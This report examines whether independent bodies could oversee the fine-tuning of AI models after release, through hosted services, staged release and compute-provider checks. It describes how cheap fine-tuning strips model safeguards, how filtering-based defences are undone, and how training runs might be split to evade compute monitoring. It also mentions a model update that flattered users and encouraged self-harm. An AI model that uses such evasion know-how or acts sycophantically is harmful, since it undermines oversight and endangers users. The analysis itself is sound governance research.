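# Can an independent third party supervise the fine-tuning of AI models after release?

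## Fine-tuning after release, and what supervising it would take

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers. A program feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicted each next word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Whoever holds the finished weights can run the model or continue training it on data of their own choosing. This further training is called fine-tuning, and it usually costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

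Most fine-tuning after release is mundane. Open-weight models are models whose weights anyone may download, and the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* mentions individual software developers, private companies and hospitals among those who fine-tune them. But fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, meaning the refusals its developer trains in and the filters it adds around the model. It can also give the model dangerous knowledge it lacked. The developer of a downloaded model cannot prevent this and normally never hears of it.

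A third-party supervisor would be a body independent of both the developer and the modifier (the person or organisation that does the further training). It would have to watch, check or stop the making of derivatives (the changed models that result).

### Adapters, and what "released" can mean

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in a model. A popular shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers to use alongside them. Most of a model's weights are in large tables. For a table W with d rows and k columns, LoRA learns two thin tables, B (d rows and r columns) and A (r rows and k columns), where r is a small number such as 16. The changed model then uses W + BA in place of W. If d and k are both 8,192, W holds about 67 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. A derivative can therefore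 be just an adapter file, which may be about half a gigabyte for a model of 70 billion parameters. One person can share this file by itself, and anyone with the original model can attach it.

"Released" also has several meanings. It can mean an open download, a gated download, or access only through a service. In a gated download, the developer or hosting site first asks for a name or agreement to some terms, then provides the same file. With service-only access, users send requests to the developer's computers and the weights never leave them. *Guardrails Under Test*, from CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre at the US military academy, calls a service-only model closed, and notes that its developer can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who is using it and for what. News reports blur these meanings. For example, Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and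 says it cut its hacking skills*, described a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot as released on 23 October 2026. On that day people could reach it only through Moonshot's apps and programming interface, and the company had given itself until 4 November to publish the weights.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, treats openness as a continuum. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests that developers move along it in stages and watch what happens at each. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) likewise treats the impossibility of recall as a basic risk of open weights.

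*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month, because withdrawing the file would not have removed existing copies.

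### Where fine-tuning happens

A supervisor could look for fine-tuning in four places. The first is a service run by the developer or by another company that hosts the model. The modifier uploads a dataset, the company trains the model on its own machines, and the modifier gets access to the result, often without receiving the weights. Closed models can be fine-tuned only in this way, unless their weights are stolen.

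The second is rented cloud chips. The modifier downloads the weights, copies them to a cloud company's machines and runs whatever training program they like. The company knows how many chips the customer has rented and for how long, but it does not ordinarily look at what the chips are computing.

The third place is an organisation's own servers. A university, bank or hospital with a rack of suitable chips can do all of this in-house, and many want to because their data must stay on site.

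The fourth is consumer hardware. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which leaves room for a LoRA run on a high-end gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The biggest open models are much larger. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has nearly 3 trillion parameters by Constantin's account, and would take up about 1.5 terabytes even at half a byte per weight. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger from modified frontier models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, since serving and fine-tuning the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise. This seems right for now, and it makes supervising the largest models easier because it pushes those who modify them towards data centres, where at least one other company is usually involved, but it doesn't help with smaller models.

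### What a supervisor would have to do

Whatever the place, supervision breaks down into five tasks:

1. Learn that a fine-tuning run is happening, or has happened.
2. Identify who is running it.
3. Inspect the data that goes in or the model that comes out.
4. Judge whether the derivative is acceptable, against some standard.
5. Act on the judgement, by stopping the run, holding back the result, getting copies taken down or penalising the modifier.

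A scheme can do some of these tasks well and be useless for others. A cloud company that checks its customers' passports can identify them but learns nothing about the data. Somebody who finds a derivative on a public website can inspect it thoroughly without knowing who made it, but by then other people may have copies. Different bodies can also handle different tasks. But if nobody learns that the run took place and the modifier keeps the derivative private, nobody can begin the other four tasks. This is normally the case when the run takes place on private servers or a gaming card.

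### How small a fine-tuning run is

The effort of training is usually counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A good approximation for language models is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments into which a program cuts the text. The 6 comes from two passes. To process one token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, which makes 4 more. (LoRA skips a good part of the second pass, so it needs roughly a third less. Its larger saving is in memory. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula takes the number in use.)

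Suppose a modifier fine-tunes a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, which is about as much text as several hundred long novels. Then:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1 × 10⁸) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

An H100, Nvidia's standard data-centre chip of recent years, sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in training, or about 40% of its theoretical peak. At that rate, the computation would take one H100 about 105,000 seconds, or 29 hours. A single server normally holds eight such chips and would finish in under four hours. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) uses a price of $4 per H100-hour for its own estimates, which would put the cost here at under $120. The paper also assumes that the chip reaches only 34% of its peak, which would add a few hours of H100 time and about $20.

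If the developer trained the same model on 15 trillion tokens, the original training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 150,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. The eight-chip server that finishes the fine-tuning in an afternoon would need about 62 years to do the original training.

This ratio is a large part of why fine-tuning is hard to supervise. A company that trains a large model from scratch needs thousands of chips for weeks or months, which is hard to hide from whoever sells the chips or the electricity. A fine-tuning run that uses eight chips for an afternoon looks like any other job in a data centre. Laws that count training compute set their thresholds far above a run of this size. Some of the changes that worry people most also take far fewer than 100 million tokens.

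### Why people want supervision

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made this widely known with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They worked with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI would fine-tune for customers while keeping the weights, and a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which anyone could get from Meta. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' own policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers with the worst grade.

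Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples undid most of its safeguards, raising its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. The training cost less than $0.20. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with a hundred. The models also complied with requests quite unlike those in the training examples.

The other half of the paper probably matters more to a supervisor. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on ordinary, harmless collections of instructions and answers, like those a business would use to make a model more helpful, and found that this weakened safeguards too. With one popular collection, called Alpaca, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. (The starting figures differ between experiments because the models were given different standing instructions.) So a modifier can make a model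 less safe by accident, without any sign of it in the data. A supervisor who read only the dataset would approve such a run; finding the damage would require testing the derivative.

Developers have since worked hard on safeguards that resist tampering. A 2025 review by the UK AI Security Institute still found that modifiers could easily undo the defences built in by fine-tuning, using dozens of examples and taking only minutes. Casper and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the best safeguard to hold up under other researchers' attacks had withstood several hundred steps of training. A step is one round of adjusting the weights on a small batch of text. They also argue that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and fine-tuning, so developers can only hope to make this onerous. It is not very onerous at present, since even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost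 tens of dollars.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. In a pilot test of terrorist misuse, CTC at West Point found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" in open-weight models altered this way.

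Supervising fine-tuning matters more as the underlying models become more capable. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The testers were also "largely unimpeded by safeguards" in the open models as released. If a model will already do something harmful, nobody has to fine-tune it first, so supervising fine-tuning would not prevent the harm. The case for supervision is strongest where the released model has a real limitation that further training would remove.

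### The alternative: leaving the material out

A developer can build such limits without a supervisor by removing hazardous text from the original training data. A model that has only been trained to refuse still has the hazardous knowledge, whereas anyone modifying a model that never saw the text has to teach it that knowledge from scratch.

In the best-known test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove biology text that could help with biological weapons. The filter flagged documents containing suspicious terms and, in one version, passed them to a small classifier for a further check. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons,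 and no worse on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with defences added after training. Harmless fine-tuning, which easily weakens refusals, did not restore the knowledge.

That is a real improvement, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. By the formula above, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or nine hours on one H100. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, get nearly the same answer from the running times reported in *Deep Ignorance*, and put the cost of one such run at about $50.

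Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences the way language models learn from text. Developers of these models already use training data filtering as their main safeguard, and usually publish the weights. Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data and found that the models got worse at viral proteins, and the drop was greater in larger models. They then fine-tuned the models on the missing sequences. In the most expensive case, a 3-billion-parameter model, full recovery on the basic prediction task took 12 to 20 H100-hours, or $47 to $79.

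Researchers disagree about whether the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* came from the filtering. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues re-examined the same models in much shorter training runs and concluded that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own (*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to go beyond filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical text out of the training data and, at regular intervals during training, also pushed the model away from predicting such text well. A model of about one billion parameters trained this way needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as a merely filtered one before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The factor was only 3 for their smallest model, so it may keep growing with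 model size, which would be very useful. So far, though, the increase is only from 0.1 million tokens to 2.1 million, and by the formula, fine-tuning on 2.1 million tokens takes about half a minute on an H100.

Filtering has reached the largest open models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because of growing fears that increasingly autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking. On the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the version for release solved 81%. Kimi K3, the model it replaced, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only a small part of the gain. Hacking may be a bad subject for filtering, since finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding one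 to exploit it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether developers can filter out abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

Filtering therefore doesn't remove the need for supervision. It limits what a model knows, but O'Brien and colleagues found that it does little to reduce toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering protects only the models whose developers choose it, and by Moonshot's count DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7% of the same hacking tasks. It also can't change the unfiltered models that people have already downloaded.

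O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to restoring filtered knowledge is getting good data, rather than computing power. Their biology questions and documents came from a larger project that also covers cybersecurity and chemistry and cost over $200,000 in all. Based on this, they estimate that collecting good data for such a run could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert work, and that a truly dangerous dataset might be much harder to assemble. If they are right, a supervisor might do better to watch for hazardous datasets than for chips. But the difficulty of getting the data depends heavily on the subject. The protein models, for example, were missing viral sequences, which are available in public databases.

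## Fine-tuning through a service that keeps the weights

If good data is the hard part of fine-tuning, a supervisor would want to work where someone other than the customer handles the data, as happens in a fine-tuning service. The host (the company running the service) can do all five of a supervisor's tasks. It knows about every run, has an account for every customer, can read the data, can test the derivative, and can switch the derivative off. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon have sold fine-tuning of closed models, and companies such as Together AI and Thinking Machines have sold it for open-weight models.

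But a host isn't a third party, because it earns money from each run and is often the model's developer. So it matters what the host checks and whether anyone outside oversees it.

### What hosts check

Hosts may do little to vet their customers. Microsoft's prerequisites for fine-tuning include a subscription to Azure, its cloud service, which customers can create for free. The host can suspend an account, but having one is weak evidence of who the customer is or what they want the model for.

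Microsoft automatically scans the training file as the customer imports it. If the scan finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer is not charged. The customer gets a message naming the type of harm, such as violence or self-harm. This kind of screening can miss harmful training sets even when it works as intended.

During the run, the host knows which model it is training and on what data. OpenAI's guide for customers, *Supervised fine-tuning*, explains that OpenAI saves a full copy of the model after each pass through the data and keeps the last three, which would help anyone investigating afterwards. Tinker, the service from Thinking Machines, gives customers more freedom by letting them supply their own loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors) and training loop (the program that directs the training). Anyone screening a Tinker job would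 therefore have to examine the customer's program as well as the data. An outsider to any of these services would have to take the host's word for which training took place, or ask for the kind of technical proof that researchers are still developing.

The test of the finished model probably matters most, because Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, concluded from this that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. OpenAI tests every fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence, private data and advice on committing crimes. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft also tests the finished model before the customer can deploy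 it.

These 13 categories mostly concern what a model is willing to write, and none directly measures whether the training gave the model a dangerous ability, such as finding security flaws in software. OpenAI's guide also doesn't give the pass marks, and customers have complained of erratic results. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's customer forum, a customer said that a model failed after being retrained with the same settings on a dataset that had passed before. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer said OpenAI had rejected training files as unsafe without explaining why. Two forum threads don't show how common such errors are, which an outside auditor could measure but a customer can't.

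Once the fine-tuned model is in use, the host can monitor the requests sent to it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes delaying an answer while further checks run, and cutting off individual users when OpenAI is confident of a violation. Businesses can attach an identifier to each of their users' requests, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business. OpenAI may also restrict identifiers linked to suspicious activity in biology or chemistry.

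Finally, the host can withdraw the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model whose safeguards Qi and colleagues had undone by fine-tuning it on ten examples.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. From 7 May 2026 it refused new jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there, and from 2 July it also refused those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027 and use their existing derivatives until OpenAI retires the underlying models. Microsoft, by contrast, has offered its current customers more time to fine-tune two older OpenAI models. A Microsoft employee announced the extension in February 2026 and put the number of customers in the hundreds (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine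 Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Some of those who lose access at OpenAI will presumably turn to open-weight models, where they can choose a host with fewer checks or use no host at all.

### Where an outsider could stand

OpenAI and Microsoft run all these checks themselves. OpenAI's guide mentions no outside body at any step, from the upload to the decision to block a model. An outside body could be added in at least three places.

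The easiest option is to audit the screening. With the host's permission, an auditor could open ordinary accounts, submit datasets already known to be harmful or harmless, and count how many harmful ones the host accepts and how many harmless ones it rejects. Repeating this every month would reveal the sort of drift that the forum customer described, and the auditor would never need to see a real customer's data.

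An auditor could also test a random sample of the derivatives. If a share p of them is harmful and the auditor tests n, the chance of picking at least one harmful model is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one model in a hundred is harmful, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If one in a thousand is harmful, the chance falls to 26%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 tests. These figures assume that the test always recognises a harmful model, which is optimistic. Sampling is therefore a good way to find out whether a host's checks work in general, but it is likely to miss a single dangerous modifier. To catch one, somebody has to test every derivative, as OpenAI and Microsoft already do.

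A third party with access to the rejection records in several hosts' logs could notice when a customer took a rejected dataset to a competitor, something a single host would not know. This is probably the best argument for a third party here, but the arrangement is probably also the most intrusive, since the records would cover businesses with trade secrets and hospitals with patient data. The hosts could reduce the exposure by sharing only digital fingerprints of rejected files, although a customer could defeat exact matching by changing the file slightly.

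### Releasing in stages

All of this depends on the host keeping the weights. A developer who plans to publish them eventually can still delay or limit the loss of control, which Tse and colleagues recommend for models whose risks are tolerable only with extra precautions. One way is staged release, which the UK AI Security Institute suggests. Another is structured access, which lets selected outsiders do more than ordinary users, such as fine-tune a model or inspect its internals, under conditions the developer controls.

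A gated download is weaker because approved applicants receive the actual file. On the model hub Hugging Face, a demonstration page called *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program* shows the strictest common version, in which applicants log in and accept conditions, and a person reviews each request. The developer then knows who first received the weights but has no technical means of stopping them from passing on copies. If a developer approves 200 applicants and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is 87%. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* nevertheless suggests that developers might one day give some weights only to verified users. That could work for a small group with good security, but it gets much harder as the group grows.

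Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published at the end of July 2026, proposes hosted fine-tuning as a separate stage in a model's release. The company wants developers to consider both what a model can do, including with its safeguards removed, and how prepared defenders are for misuse. A developer might first let a limited group only send requests, then open access to the public under monitoring, and eventually publish the weights. Hosted fine-tuning would come somewhere before that last step. Thinking Machines concedes that hosted fine-tuning allows worse misuse than sending requests does, but argues that it is less risky than publishing the weights because the host can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access.

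Defenders would get to use the model early to find and fix weaknesses, vetted defenders could fine-tune it into security tools, and vetted safety researchers could study its internals. The stages needn't end in publication. At each stage, the developer would choose "the most open option the evidence supports".

The company's account of its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, shows what this evidence might look like. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release: Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, and these versions did no better than existing open-weight models on weapons and hacking tests. This experiment is sensible because it measures something close to what modifiers will have. However, it covers only the removal of safeguards, and a modifier might also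 add dangerous knowledge that the model lacked.

Thinking Machines used a relative standard, asking whether Inkling would add material risk beyond that of models people could already download. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable on its own. If every developer compares its model only with the last release, nobody has to judge whether the total risk is too high.

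The proposal also leaves the developer to decide when to move from one stage to the next. Outside testers contribute findings, but Thinking Machines doesn't propose giving them a veto. It lists what evidence should justify each move as an open question, and plans to publish a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping.

Inkling skipped the middle stage. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), its full weights were on Hugging Face when fine-tuning on Tinker opened. Tinker also doesn't necessarily keep the weights, since Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* currently let customers download their fine-tuned models and use them in their own environment. This matters little when the original model is already public, but the company would have to turn downloads off for a model it wanted to hold back. It already has stricter terms in its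 *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service*, which forbid users to fine-tune or download the models they cover.

### GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, which also co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, began a staged release of GLM-5.3. It announced the model but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On ExploitBench, a test of turning real flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 24.4% for its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

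Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes the whole gain to further training on the same base model. GLM-5.2 was already an open-weight model, so Z.ai had in effect shown how much hacking ability further training can add to a model that anyone can download. But the training took far more than an afternoon on eight chips. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it required more practice environments than Z.ai's developers could build themselves, so they had AI agents build some.

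Tse and colleagues describe a release in which vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then a service gave wider access, and finally the weights came out. The stages seem to have overlapped. SiliconANGLE reported at the launch that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use GLM-5.3, and subscriptions started at $18 a month. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, only the most sensitive exploit features were reserved for the partners. Z.ai put the full weights on Hugging Face on 28 August.

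KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), from a German site for IT professionals, concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved. Z.ai chose the partners and decided when the work was finished. The two-week delay was also short compared with the roughly 90 days that security researchers usually give a vendor to fix a flaw, and Z.ai had just published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. An independent supervisor would have needed the power to extend the delay, or at least to publish what the partners found.

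Withholding a model can also hinder defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests.

### After the download

Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public it could not control how people modified or used the model. The developer's supervision ends almost entirely at that point, but other companies may still be able to check what people do with the model.

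Most people who modify GLM-5.3 will need rented machines or a service that can check them, because the model is so large. It has 753 billion parameters and takes up about 1.5 terabytes in full. KIberblick puts the most heavily compressed copy at 217 gigabytes and estimates that a computer costing around €10,000 could just about load a moderately compressed one. That is enough to run the model, but fine-tuning normally takes considerably more memory. Public records are less helpful for supervision, because a modifier who keeps a derivative private won't appear in them. At one point Hugging Face counted 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month but listed only 3 fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones, though one person can account for several downloads and many downloads never lead to fine-tuning.

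Once a model's weights can be downloaded, customers can switch to another host. Microsoft advertises itself as the only place that offers fine-tuning of GPT-4o, so a customer it refuses has nowhere else to go. With GLM-5.3, other companies can sell the same model. Featherless' *GLM 5.3* (2026) lists it at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, exactly what Z.ai charges. A host that turns a customer away loses the fee, and any supervisor relying on that host can no longer monitor that customer. Slow checks and mistaken rejections also drive away honest customers, so careful hosts lose business to careless ones.

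A developer has a commercial reason to keep the weights for a while, since it is the only seller of fine-tuning for the model until it publishes them. Sacra's *Thinking Machines monetizes open weights*, an investor research piece, argues that Thinking Machines' business works only if it can turn free distribution into paid services before open weights become a commodity. But the advantage of waiting shrinks once a competitor publishes an equally good model.

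According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's licence requires a company to pass a security review before any commercial use if it sells access to the model or fine-tuning of it and has revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months. Z.ai sets the scope and method, so the reviewer is the developer, not an independent body. The condition also covers companies such as Microsoft and Amazon but exempts small hosts, which are probably more likely to have weak checks. A rule binding every host would stop hosts from benefiting from carelessness, but it still wouldn't cover people who can modify the model on their own machines.

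Checks by hosts are more promising when the people fine-tuning a model mean no harm. A hospital that has accidentally weakened a model's safeguards would want to know, and has no reason to leave a host for telling it.

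## Checks by the companies that rent out computing power

A modifier who avoids fine-tuning services still needs chips, and many modifiers rent them. The company that rents them out, called a compute provider, has the modifier's payment details, knows how many chips the modifier is using and can switch them off. Several researchers have therefore proposed that compute providers monitor AI training on behalf of governments. However, they had very large training runs in mind, and a typical fine-tuning run is many thousands of times smaller.

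### Know-your-customer checks

Banks must verify their clients' identities under rules meant to stop money laundering and terrorist financing. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that US compute providers run similar know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The government would set a threshold for the total computation a customer buys, measured in FLOP, and customers would have to pass the checks before crossing it. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they already have the figures needed to apply the threshold.

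The provider would collect the customer's registration documents and the names of its directors and beneficial owners (the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it), and compare them with official registers. It would also ask in general terms what the computing power was for, and watch for use that didn't fit the answer, such as apparent training by a customer who had said it would run a finished model. The provider would report customers who matched a profile that the government had marked as high-risk, for example because nobody could tell where their money came from, or because they wanted far more computing power than today's leading models need. The government could then forbid the sale.

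Egan and Heim consider this more precise than controls on chip sales. After allowing a chip to be exported, a government can't get it back or control how the buyer uses it, but a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time.

Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold at about the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Outside estimates put that at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 14 million hours on one H100 chip. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 29 hours on the same chip. They set the threshold this high deliberately, arguing that monitoring all AI training would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They acknowledge that their scheme would miss some models that need little computation but already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons.

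The history of banking supports their point about cost. By one estimate they cite, US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. That history also shows that a duty to report achieves little until somebody enforces it. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began splitting large sums across days and accounts, which is known as structuring.

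Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues developed the idea further in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which gives compute providers four roles. As a securer, the provider protects its customers' models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores information about customers and their chip use, which the authorities can request. As a verifier, it checks whether what customers tell the authorities is true. As an enforcer, it refuses or cuts off customers who break the rules.

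The securer's role matters little for the fine-tuning of open-weight models, because the original weights are already public. Record keeping helps a supervisor learn that a run took place and who was behind it, and enforcement can stop the run. None of the four roles includes deciding whether a derivative model is acceptable. Someone else has to make that decision, and would need to know more about the derivative than a computing provider normally can.

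### What a provider can observe

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes what a provider can measure. A provider always knows which chips a customer has reserved and for how long, because it has to set them aside. To keep the equipment running, it also records how much data passes between servers, how much goes in and out over the internet, and how much energy the machines use. Existing tools can measure how busy each chip's cores are and how heavily the chip uses its memory, and some providers collect these figures. Providers don't collect the customer's code, training data or settings, because that would violate the customer's privacy.

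The number of chip-hours used limits how much computation a job can do. An H100 can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, so in 29 hours it can do at most about 10²⁰ FLOP.

The other measurements help show what kind of job it is. In a training run that spans many servers, the servers usually have to combine their results after every step, so large amounts of data pass between them at regular intervals while little or none leaves the data centre. A model that serves the public has a constant flow of requests and answers over the internet. The differences are not always so clear, because a weather simulation can also keep many servers busy for weeks, and a customer might try to pass off a training run as one.

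Seferis and Fist turn this into a test. The provider first asks the customer whether the job is training, and accepts a yes without checking it. Otherwise, it compares three quantities with fixed limits: the total number of operations the job could perform, the number per second, and the speed of the connections between servers. A job that reaches all three limits counts as training. If it reaches one or two, it is "potentially training", and if it reaches none, it is "non-training". They suggest a limit of 10²⁴ for the total number of operations. That is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ at which developers had to report their training runs under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

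The test is more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a real case. Seferis and Fist think this is acceptable because few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so inspecting one of them unnecessarily does little harm. They also point out that a customer can disguise a job only by adding to it. Fake internet traffic might make training look like a public service, but it can't reduce the computation training needs.

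Seferis and Fist argue for such a test but did not try it on real jobs, so its error rate is unknown. Google and MIT have published records of jobs on their own machines, and researchers have tried to classify jobs from such records. But Seferis and Fist note that these collections don't represent frontier training, so accuracy on them would be weak evidence of accuracy on the jobs that matter here.

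### Large jobs split across accounts

A developer can try to avoid a compute threshold by splitting the training across accounts. The simplest way is to train the model for a while on one account, save the half-trained weights, and continue from them on a second account, perhaps with another provider. The developer can also use several accounts to train copies of the model at the same time on different parts of the data, regularly combining their updates.

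To catch this, Seferis and Fist would have the provider collect all of a customer's jobs that might be training and look at every period in which they ran. The provider would add up the operations of jobs that ran one after another, and of jobs that ran side by side if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. If any combination exceeded the legal threshold, or ran fast enough to reach it within a few years, the provider would mark the customer for inspection.

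The speed limit is meant to stop developers from avoiding the checks by splitting up a run. Splitting a run into 200 consecutive jobs makes each job 200 times smaller, but each one still has to run as fast as before to finish the model in a reasonable time. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer will not wait more than about 18 months. They would set the speed limit low enough that anyone staying under it would need at least three years, by which time the model would be out of date.

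Splitting a training run across accounts that work at the same time is harder to catch, because researchers have found ways to train with much less communication. Seferis and Fist cite experiments on models of up to a billion parameters that cut the data exchanged about 500-fold. They expect the exchanges in a frontier run to stay large and regular enough to notice, but concede that their method would fail if developers learned to train large models with almost no communication.

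The method also depends on providers reporting large jobs to each other or to a central body, because otherwise a customer with accounts at three companies looks like three smaller customers. Seferis and Fist think such reporting is technically easy, since they expect fewer than ten providers to be capable of hosting frontier training. The obstacle is political, because the US, the EU and China would have to cooperate.

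### Small fine-tuning runs

The 70-billion-parameter fine-tuning run is far below all of the limits. On one server with eight H100s, it could perform at most about 10²⁰ operations, a ten-thousandth of the suggested limit. If a run of 10²⁶ operations must take at least three years, the speed limit is about 10¹⁸ operations per second, and the server's peak is less than 1% of that. A job on a single server also doesn't need to exchange data with other servers. The provider would therefore classify the run as "non-training" unless the customer said it was training.

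Fine-tuning a bigger model is somewhat easier to notice. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so holding GLM-5.3's 1.5 terabytes of weights takes at least three servers. Fine-tuning the model across three servers might exceed the limit for the connections and count as "potentially training", but running the uncompressed model for ordinary users also takes three servers. Even a flagged job would not lead to an inspection, because its total computation and speed would still be far too low.

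Closer measurement could probably pick out more fine-tuning runs, but LoRA makes this harder. Full fine-tuning normally keeps several extra numbers in memory for every weight in the model. LoRA needs them only for the small adapter, so its memory use is closer to that of just running the model. The modifier has no reason to split such a small job across accounts. If they did, the accounts would only have to exchange updates to the adapter.

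Even if a provider could recognise every fine-tuning run, it could not tell which ones were harmful, because it cannot infer a run's purpose from its size. A hospital teaching a model to summarise patient notes and somebody teaching it to help with cyberattacks could use the same chips for the same number of hours. Removing safeguards may take much less computing power than either. Qi and colleagues used ten examples to do it on Llama 2. If each example is 200 tokens long and the model sees it five times, the training takes about one second on an H100.

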